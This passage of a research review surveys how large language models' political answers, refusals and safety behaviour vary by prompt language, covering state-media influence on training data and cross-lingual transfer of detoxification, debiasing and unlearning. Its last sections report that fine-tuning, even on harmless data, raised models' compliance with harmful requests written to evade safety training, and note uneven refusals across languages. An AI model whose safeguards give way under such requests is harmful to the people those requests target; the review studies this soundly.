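Giving each answer a single label also leaves out how the model argues. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, examined two long ChatGPT 5.2 analyses of one document, a list of "red lines" that Ukrainian civic organisations published in 2019 and warned the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, not to cross. He gave the model the English text twice, once in a conversation in Russian and once in Ukrainian, and each time asked for a translation, an analysis of the document's political meaning and a description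 of its signatories.

The two analyses agreed on the date, the types of organisation that had signed and Zelensky's 73% of the vote, but they judged the document and its signatories differently. The Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and described the document as limiting the sovereignty of an elected government. The Ukrainian one called them a professionalised, pro-Western civic elite and treated their demands as a normal restraint from below on those in power.

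Smirnov ran only one conversation in each language, so we don't know how much two Russian conversations would have differed. He also interpreted the texts without independent coders. He suggests that Russian text about Ukrainian civic groups comes disproportionately from state media and allied outlets, but he could not inspect the training data. He considers whether the model was adapting properly to its readers, but the legitimacy of the signatories' actions should not depend on the reader's language.

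### When the model's origin matters more

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, studied refusals and errors rather than slant. Their 145 questions about Chinese politics covered protests, dissidents and other subjects, many of which the Chinese government had censored. They put each question to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally in 100 separate conversations.

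When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the differences between languages were much smaller than those between Chinese and American models.

The accuracy results are less uniform. DeepSeek's Chinese answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the OpenAI models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at around 8%, were within the OpenAI models' range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

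Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models were less capable or had learned from censored text. On 30 less sensitive questions, the difference in refusals was much smaller, which suggests that lower capability was not the main cause. Learning from censored Chinese text should produce a large difference between Chinese and English prompts, but they found only a small one. They think Chinese rules that require developers to restrict political content are a likely cause, but they stress that their study is observational. Most of the models date from 2023.

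Lim and Röttger found that on China-related issues the prompt's language mattered more than the model's origin, while Pan and Xu found the reverse. The results are compatible because the studies measured different behaviour. Pan and Xu asked directly about people and events that censors target, and DeepSeek often refused. Lim and Röttger asked for letters, reports and stories, and DeepSeek refused only 3.7% of the Chinese-language prompts about China. The language strongly affected which side its texts favoured, but a developer's restrictions may determine whether a user gets an answer.

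### What a questionnaire can measure

Many researchers instead give models political questionnaires designed for people. The best known, the Political Compass, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and converts the answers into two scores from −10 to 10. One score runs from economic left to right, the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Because a model has to choose one of four answers to each statement, small changes to the test can have large effects.

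In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. They repeated it with machine translations of the English statements and with reworded statements in all three languages. The table shows each model's economic score in Spanish minus its score in English, so positive numbers mean further right in Spanish.

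| Model | Official versions | Machine-translated Spanish | Reworded Spanish and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

With the official versions of the statements, GPT-3.5 scored further right in Spanish than in English, and Mistral scored further left. With the reworded statements, GPT-3.5's shift disappeared and the other four models all scored further left in Spanish. This was partly because rewording the English statements had raised four models' English scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A different questionnaire changed the pattern again.

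GPT-3.5 scored much further right in French than in English in all three versions of the test. In the official versions, it scored 4.8 points further right in French, while GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that language affects these scores, but that the scores apply to a particular test in a particular language and are not evidence of a fixed ideology.

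In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer order and other details for each test condition. They identified further problems with interpreting the scores. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic scale and 4.4 towards authoritarian on the social scale. Random answers average out at the centre, so a small model that doesn't understand the statements can look moderate.

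Language typically moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But when Debevc and colleagues told the models to answer in roles such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, the roles usually kept the same positions relative to one another in every language. They infer that a model uses broadly the same political map in every language, with slight shifts caused by translation and wording. They therefore treat language as a factor in the measurement, not as proof that a model has a different worldview in each language. Their test is good evidence that the models can tell political positions apart in many languages, but weaker evidence about what a model will write when someone asks about a particular war or government without assigning the model a role.

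In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found very few significant differences between models' answers in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The differences were mainly stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. They used 239 statements from online voter guides and analysed the six of 15 models whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Excluding unstable models reduces noise, but it may also remove the models most sensitive to language. The text available in these languages may also differ less than Russian and Ukrainian text about Zelensky, because their speakers are not on opposing sides of a war.

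Even within one language, a model's apparent politics can depend on the test. Barmettler also gave the models a Swiss voter guide in German. Their answers to the guide agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the real ballots most models agreed more with centre and centre-right parties.

A difference of one or two points on the Political Compass is poor evidence that a model is more left-wing in Spanish. Lim and Röttger have stronger results on China because they used 100 different requests, let the models write freely and found a shift in the same direction in all four models.

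### Consistent answers can still be wrong or slanted

A consistent model may favour the same political side in every language, just as it may repeat the same false answer. Weeber and colleagues trained two models on English party manifestos to favour left-wing or right-wing positions. The models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages, so the models became more partisan while remaining consistent.

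Consistency can also come from a habit of giving one answer. Grok and Qwen both scored 83.3% on the Swiss ballots, but Grok answered No to nearly everything. If Grok had chosen its few Yes answers at random in each language, it would still have been consistent on about 61% of the votes:

0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87 ≈ 0.61.

The same calculation gives only 13% for GPT-5.4, which answered Yes about half the time, so its 97.9% is much better evidence that it responded to the proposals themselves.

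GPT-5.4 was not neutral, though. Its German answers matched the result of 47 of the 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 in which at least 45% of voters chose the losing side. It may have learned some of the results from its training text, but it still gave the majority's answer. The instruction to answer only Yes or No ruled out a neutral reply, which would have set out the arguments on both sides.

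## How state-controlled media reaches chatbot answers

Every model that Lim and Röttger tested wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, but a model's answers alone cannot show why. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training text, combining six studies. They argue that governments that control the press shape the text available online in their country's language, that developers train models on this text, and that the models then reproduce its point of view. They acknowledge that none of the six studies could prove this by itself.

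### Scripted news in the training text

China's Publicity Department, which oversees propaganda, scripts news articles that newspapers reprint, increasingly word for word. Stanford SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice* summarises earlier research that found scripted articles grew from 7% to 20% of front-page news between 2012 and 2021. They also made up about 10% of homepage articles on Sina.com, a popular news portal.

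In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for such text in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and compared the list with two sets of state-coordinated articles. One set was scripted news, and the other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

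Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two texts share no five-word runs and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. A document counted as a match at 0.2 or above. If two articles each contain 500 different runs, they need to share 100 of them:

100 ÷ (√500 × √500) = 0.2.

A critical essay could therefore match if it quoted a long official statement.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was far higher for documents about Chinese leaders and political institutions. It peaked at 24% for documents that mention plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee, according to the team's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The page also states that 1.64% is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Wikipedia's share is therefore only about 0.04%, and the ratio reflects that small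 share as much as the amount of state media. The 24% figure is more informative, because a model answering a question about the Party will draw mainly on text about the Party.

Removing official websites from the training text would not solve the problem. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites that had repeated the wording.

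Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a different web collection by site address and found that state media sites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The first study's figures give about the same share (12% of 1.64%), although the two teams used different lists of sites. A search by address alone would therefore miss most of the official wording.

In languages with less text online, state media can make up a much larger share of the collection. Li and colleagues found that it supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. It also supplied 7.0% of pages in Hausa, but almost all of those came from outlets that the researchers classed as editorially independent. In Uyghur, about 59% of the state media pages came from outlets they classed as state-controlled, a category that since 2025 has also included the US government's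 Voice of America and Radio Free Asia.

### Phrases that models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text and could have filtered state media out of it. The second study therefore tested whether their models had memorised any state media. Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to select 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of ordinary Chinese web text. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first half of each phrase and asked for the rest.

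An answer counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn it into the real ending, so a model could get up to three characters wrong in a ten-character ending. By this standard, the models completed 3–10% of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the ordinary ones.

This is good evidence that the models' training data contained the wording of state media, but it does not show how much state media the data contained. Official slogans recur in nearly identical form, so a model may memorise them more easily than ordinary sentences, or even predict the ending of one from similar slogans. A model's ability to complete a slogan also does not show that the slogan affects its answers to other questions.

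### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested that effect directly. The researchers chose Llama 2 13B because it had been trained on almost no Chinese state media, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article for Fortune. They trained each copy of the model further on one of three collections: scripted news, other articles from state-controlled media, or general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They asked the copies about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable than a baseline model's. The baseline was the same model, trained to follow instructions but given no additional Chinese text.

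If the extra text had no effect, each copy would have given the more favourable answer in about half of the comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model did so almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Unscripted state media also made its answers more favourable, but by less, and general web text had the smallest effect. Comparing the collections separates the effect of the scripted articles from the effect of simply training on more Chinese text.

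*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, gives translated answers to one of the questions, whether China is an autocracy. The baseline model's answer was that China is an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer was that China is not an autocracy but a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

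The additional training also affected answers in other languages, but less than in Chinese. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another companion page, the effect on other languages was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese, which share many tokens with the Chinese training text. Gaber and colleagues similarly found that invented facts spread more easily between languages when the languages used the same learned values for matching tokens.

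The experiment gives the strongest causal evidence in the paper, but it exaggerates how quickly the text would affect a commercial model. The researchers trained the copies on 6,400 scripted articles in a row, at the end of training, and they caution that recently added documents influence a model more. In CulturaX, where 1.64% of Chinese documents match, 6,400 matching documents would be spread among about 390,000 Chinese documents, along with text in many other languages. The 80% figure is the share of comparisons won, so it doesn't show how much more favourable the answers became.

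### The same questions in Chinese and English

If state media has the same effect on commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in their fourth study with 828 questions about six countries and their leaders and institutions, such as whether a named leader is a good one. They put each question to the models in both languages.

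Nine people then compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The newsletter article *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that the figure for questions about other countries was 52.8%, which was not meaningfully different from chance. This control matters because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models tend to rate leaders of all kinds more highly in Mandarin. A general tendency to be more polite in Chinese would have raised the second figure too.

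The fifth study used 822 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese, taken from a public collection of conversations. GPT-4o translated the questions into English, and LLM judges compared the answers. The table shows how often the judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China. Its figures for the researchers' own questions come from Osmonbekov, and those for users' questions come from *State Media Influences LLM Responses*.

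| Model | Researchers' questions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% | nearly 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | around 68% |

Waight and colleagues found that the stronger model in each family showed the larger difference between languages on their questions, and they conclude that the effect grows with model size. If so, capability gains widen the gap, perhaps because stronger models reproduce each language's dominant account more closely. But the comparison includes only two models from each company, the companies have not published the models' sizes, and the models within a family differ in other ways too.

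The comparison also depends on which questions are used. GPT-4o showed a larger difference than Claude 3 Sonnet on the researchers' questions but a smaller one on users' questions. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so the judges may account for some of the variation between the two families.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one of its official languages. The government of such a country can strongly influence what people publish in that language. The threshold excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, whose speakers are spread across many countries with different media laws. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom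 Index, which gives higher scores to countries with freer media.

The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its language was more favourable than the answer in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time for countries in the worst category of the press-freedom index and 54% of the time for those in the best. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages differed little, and for some the local-language answer was slightly less favourable.

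The result makes it less likely that the Chinese findings reflect something specific to the Chinese language. The researchers stress that it is a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online, so a model may give bland descriptions that seem favourable next to a detailed English answer. English-language journalists may also write more critically about repressive governments than about democratic ones. In that case, the difference between languages would grow with repression even if the local-language text were neutral.

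### Do current models still do this?

The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since retired most of the models. Messing, one of the researchers, therefore led a replication on models from 2026. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be relative to the English ones. The correlation across countries was −0.89, so differences in press freedom account statistically for about 79% of the variation between countries (the square of the correlation). The correlation does not measure how much the answers change as press freedom falls.

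Messing counts 38 countries, apparently because he includes China. The companion page *Cross-National Audit* plots China separately from the other 37, as a reference point based on the questions from the fourth study.

The replication also put the 828 prompts to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, all nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six language models judged the answers. This improves on the original design, in which one model judged models from its own family.

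In the original paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The replication left out every question that a model had refused in either language. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions in both languages and refuses each of the other 20 in one language only. If the Chinese answer is more favourable in 56 of the 80, the replication's method gives a rate of 70%. The original method would also count the other 20 questions, usually against the language in which the model refused.

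| Treatment of refusals | All 20 refusals in Chinese | All 20 refusals in English |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, if every refusal loses | 56 of 100 = 56% | 76 of 100 = 76% |
| Replication | 56 of 80 = 70% | 56 of 80 = 70% |

The new rule allows a cleaner comparison of what the answers say, but it may remove the most sensitive questions. It affects Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro most, removing 23.8% and 22.5% of their prompts, respectively. In the test on many countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%. Changes in a model family's score since the original paper could therefore be partly due to the new rule.

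A small difference between languages can also hide a strong slant in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the comparisons with its English ones, because the English answers were already very favourable. They called the political system a "whole-process people's democracy", which is the Party's own term. In *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers therefore compared different models' answers in the same language. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, s, and estimates the chance that A beats B as

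s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Its answer should therefore be the more favourable one in about 98% (40 ÷ 41) of comparisons with an average model.

Messing reports that current models also completed substantially more of both the state phrases and the ordinary web phrases than the older models did, so they seem to recall their training text better in general. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers now search the whole answer for the best match, rather than only its beginning. They rescored the older models in the same way, but those models' answers could be at most 64 tokens long, compared with 256 for the new ones, and a match is more likely in a longer answer. The researchers also instructed only the new models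 to continue the text without comment.

### How reliable are the judges?

Most of these results depend on language models deciding which of two answers is more favourable. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested four LLM judges on English and Chinese versions of the same comparisons and found that between 11.1% and 14.4% of the verdicts changed with the language. When the judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, but when they did choose, they picked the Chinese version more often.

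Waight and colleagues' design guards against such a preference. They translated the answers so that the judge could compare each pair once in English and once in the other language. Each answer appeared once in its original form, so a preference for original over translated text should roughly cancel out. For GPT-3.5's answers about China, the judge's 72.6% was also close to the human raters' 75.3%.

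The evidence is less reassuring for the smaller languages in the sixth study. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes a test of five judges in 25 languages. Their agreement averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and was lower in low-resource languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites evidence that judges also rate answers in those languages more leniently. If leniency made local-language answers look more favourable, it could strengthen the correlation with press freedom, since several of the least free countries have low-resource languages. The comparisons shown in English should limit this problem, although translation errors could still affect them.

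### Is the training text really the cause?

Even if models favour a government in its own language, the cause could be post-training rather than web text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the post-trained versions from the same developers. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Their scores are the natural logarithm of the odds that a model favours a country, so 0 means no preference.

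In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, which is not significantly different from 0. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Chinese text in the pretraining data was therefore not enough to make Qwen's base model openly favour China, although a base model may have preferences that this kind of question does not reveal. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

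However, Waight and colleagues' argument is about how answers change between languages, and Bladon and Bent's results partly support it. When the questions were in Chinese instead of English, all seven base models moved towards China, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Among the post-trained models, five moved towards China and two moved away, but the average shift did not differ significantly from that of the base models. Post-training may thus largely determine how much a model favours China overall, while pretraining contributes to the difference between languages.

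This interpretation is tentative because the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the scores of two of the base models are hard to interpret. A language model also translated the questions into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the wording could have encouraged answers like those in state media.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to the training-data explanation. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in three model families' training text had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions the models took. Most of the base models already showed this link. But the text was mostly English, and a correlation across eight issues is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the training text.

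Political restrictions can also affect answers without any slanted news in the training data. Osmonbekov describes a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models for political criticism. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning often cited laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. A model can learn about such laws from accurate text, so removing state media would not necessarily prevent these refusals.

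The evidence that state media affects commercial models' answers is strong but indirect. The decisive test would be to retrain GPT-5.5 without state media in its training data, which the researchers could not do. They also found no evidence that companies meant to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they took control of the press.

### Which answer is accurate?

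The comparisons measure which answer is more favourable, and the more favourable answer is not always less accurate. Both answers may be true but incomplete. For example, one might mention only that a country's central bank halved inflation, and the other only that the president dismissed the bank's governor.

There is more reason to prefer the model's answer from before the additional training when the question is whether China is an autocracy, because a single party holds power there and voters cannot remove it. Whether someone is "a good leader" depends on the reader's values. To measure factual errors, researchers would need to check the statements in each answer against independent evidence. Without that check, translating every question into English before answering it would remove the difference between languages, but the answers could then leave out whatever the English-language press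 leaves out.

### State media in search results

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up a government's account while they answer. Li and colleagues tested this by giving four models, including GPT-4o, articles from state media and asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved.

Articles from Wikipedia brought the models' English answers closer to Wikipedia's account in seven of eight settings. Articles from state media moved the answers further from it in eight of 16 settings and closer in only two. Part of Wikipedia's advantage comes from the test's design, because the test also used Wikipedia to judge the answers.

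The comparison between kinds of state media doesn't have this problem. When each question came with articles only from the country associated with its language, the answers differed more between languages. The effect was largest when the articles were in English, which governments use to address foreign readers. Articles from all the countries in the dispute made the answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate by the Wikipedia standard. All four models tested are now old.

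A chatbot's answers also depend on which sites it can reach and how it treats them. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that a Reporters Without Borders investigation found most chatbots gave users access to Russian state media under EU sanctions. But chatbots that can reach state media do not necessarily repeat its claims. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically.

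State media has never made up more than about 0.6% of pages in English web crawls, but Li and colleagues found that the state-controlled share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters, which also count as state media, began to block the programs that collect web pages, while state-controlled outlets mostly did not.

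## Training experiments: does improvement in one language carry over?

When Weeber and colleagues trained models on English party manifestos, the models' political answers shifted almost equally in five Western European languages. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so it would help if every improvement carried over to other languages in this way. Researchers check whether improvements do so by training a model in one language and testing it in others. They have also studied whether models trained for speakers of one language give those speakers more accurate or safer answers.

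### Less abuse after English training

A model given the start of a hostile sentence may continue it with slurs or threats. Researchers call such text toxic, and they call training a model to write less of it detoxification. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tried to detoxify six models using only English examples. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same text, one harmless and one toxic. DPO adjusts the model's parameters to make the harmless continuation more likely and the toxic one less likely.

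Before and after training on about 24,600 pairs, the models wrote 25 continuations of each hostile opening in 17 languages, and an automatic service scored them for toxicity. mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the openings before training and 3.9% afterwards. The rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23. The larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, may have improved less because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their parameters, compared with all of mGPT's.

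Li and colleagues also found that English examples worked in other languages because the same neurons responded to hostile text in several languages and made toxic words in those languages more likely. The English training made these neurons less active. Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because the model had seen less text in these languages and represented them less like English.

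Earlier research had found that training a model to refuse malicious instructions in English transferred poorly to other languages. Both results can be right, because toxicity depends largely on particular words, while a dangerous request can be polite, so a model has to understand what the user wants to recognize one.

### What the user loses

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the side effects of English training more closely. They began with seven chat models and 20 languages but dropped three models that often answered in the wrong language even before training. Llama 3, for example, answered non-English prompts in the language of the prompt only 15% of the time.

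They trained two versions of each of the remaining four models on the same material, one using only the harmless continuations (supervised fine-tuning) and the other using the pairs (DPO). The table shows the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, of the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over the languages other than English.

| Model | Before training | Harmless examples only | Harmless and toxic pairs |
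|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.442 |

Training on harmless examples alone made all four models more toxic. DPO made all of them less toxic, though Gemma improved only a little. Both methods used the same harmless text, so the difference must come from DPO itself and the toxic examples it also uses.

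After DPO, Llama 3.1 answered in the user's language less often. In one example, it continued a German prompt without abuse, but no longer in German. These answers do not account for the improvement in the table, because the researchers scored only continuations in the prompt's language. A German speaker who cannot read English would still be worse off. The two Aya models, which their developers had deliberately trained on 23 languages, kept answering in the user's language but became less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that whenever an improvement transferred, at least one measure of language ability got worse.

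In the Gemma and Llama models, toxicity fell more in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. The correlation between a language's share and the change in its toxicity score ranged from −0.30 to −0.60, where −1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The Aya models showed no significant correlation with a language's share of either Common Crawl or the multilingual collection used in their training. Similarity to English in grammar, language family or geography did not predict the reduction in toxicity in any model. Dutch, for example, is closely related to English but benefited little.

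### Stereotypes in other languages

For stereotypes, supervised fine-tuning worked better than DPO. Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 95,000 English sentences in which someone had changed the group, for example from "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". This reduced bias in nearly every model and test. DPO clearly helped only the Aya models, but its training set had just 1,100 examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

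The side effects were also larger. The models answered exam questions less accurately, wrote less varied text and switched to the wrong language more often. The benefits varied by language. In Llama 3.1, the training reduced racial stereotypes in English, Korean and Turkish but not in French or German, although both have far more text online than Turkish. Having abundant text in a language therefore doesn't guarantee that an improvement will carry over to it.

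Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, tried two ways of reducing bias in XLM-RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, and got different results. In one, they trained the model further on English text in which the groups mentioned had been swapped. In the other, they used English text to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that was associated with bias, then removed that direction whenever the model processed a sentence. The table shows how much each method reduced the bias score.

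| Method | English | Chinese | Russian | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on swapped groups | 13% | 5% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Removing an internal direction | 22% | 38% | 24% | 34% | 23% |

The extra training mostly affected English, while removing the direction worked at least as well in the other languages. This suggests that some of the bias lies in a part of the model that all five languages share. But treatment is still far from equal, since a 34% reduction lowers Thai's bias score from 63.4 to about 41.6, which is still higher than English's original 37.1. XLM-RoBERTa doesn't write answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot would remain fluent after the same change.

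Both studies used tests based on American stereotypes, so their results may not apply to prejudices specific to other countries.

### Deleting a fact, refusing a request

If a model falsely describes someone as a criminal, that person might ask the developer to remove the claim. Machine unlearning is meant to do this by training the model to stop producing particular information. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing information in one language also removes it in others. They trained Aya Expanse 8B in ten languages on information about 200 invented authors, then trained it in one language to forget two of those authors.

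After unlearning in one language, the model became less likely to give the deleted answers in that language, but it mostly still gave them in the other nine. Three unlearning methods produced similar results. The effect spread somewhat further between closely related or high-resource languages, such as English and French, and similarity in grammar was the best predictor of spread.

The researchers had taught the model each fact in all ten languages, so it may have stored the fact separately in each, as the experiments by Gaber and colleagues would suggest. The same could happen with a false accusation that appears on websites in several languages. Deleting it in English could leave it in Farsi, so a developer would have to test every language people might ask in.

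Unlearning can also change answers it was not meant to affect. Farashah and colleagues trained the model to answer "unknown" to questions that invited a national stereotype. Without an extra constraint to preserve its other behaviour, the model also tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions.

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave 4,900 prompts about demographic groups, in both English and Swahili, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. This difference would be expected if its refusal training depended on English wording, and it resembles what Oppong and colleagues found inside much smaller models.

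However, Zhang and her co-authors compared finished products and did not train any models, so they could not isolate the cause. Fewer refusals also do not necessarily mean more prejudice. The share of stereotyped answers differed between languages by up to 12 percentage points on some subjects, but Gemini's share of neutral-toned answers doubled in Swahili.

### National models

Several governments and companies have responded to the dominance of English by building "sovereign" models, meant to reflect their country's language and culture. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, tested ten models in six languages with questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Two of the models, Typhoon from Thailand and Nordic from Sweden, are versions of Llama 3 8B with further training in local languages, so comparing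 them with Llama 3 gives an idea of what that training achieved.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Version trained for the region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Thai | 47.1% | 45.8% |
| Correct answers, Norwegian | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| Fluency in Thai, from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fluency in Norwegian, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Typhoon wrote much better Thai than Llama 3 but answered questions about Thailand no more accurately. Nordic did not improve on either measure. The differences in accuracy are too small to show that local training did harm, since one percentage point is only a few questions. The fluency ratings in Chae and colleagues' study come from only 15 native speakers across all six languages.

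Some models did better in their developer's home language. Alibaba's Qwen2 models scored highest in Chinese, and Exaone, from the South Korean company LG, was the best small model in Korean. But the American model GPT-4o gave the most correct answers in the other five languages, with 95% correct in Norwegian.

*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which stereotypes people in the United States, the Netherlands and China recognise. The models usually assumed that people everywhere would recognise a stereotype. With English instructions, GPT-5.2 correctly identified only 13% of the stereotypes that Americans do not recognise. Further training on ordinary instructions in local languages made the open-weight models less likely to wrongly assume that a stereotype was recognised. Adding more training data, up to 200,000 examples, did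 not steadily improve the results.

The national models also had weaker safeguards. Chae and colleagues gave the smaller models 750 harmful requests written to get around their safety training. Llama 3 8B complied with 15.6% of them, and Typhoon and Nordic complied two to three times as often. Typhoon and Nordic both started out as Llama 3, so their further training probably weakened its safeguards. The 750 requests were variations on only ten, so they covered few kinds of harm.

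### Harmless training can weaken safeguards

That training did not have to contain anything dangerous. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 ordinary questions and answers with the help of a language model and checked that none was about a harmful subject. They translated the set from English into eight languages and trained separate copies of six small chat models in each of the nine languages. They then gave every copy 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it had been trained in. The table shows how often some of the smallest models complied.

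| Model and training language | English requests, before → after | Requests in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |

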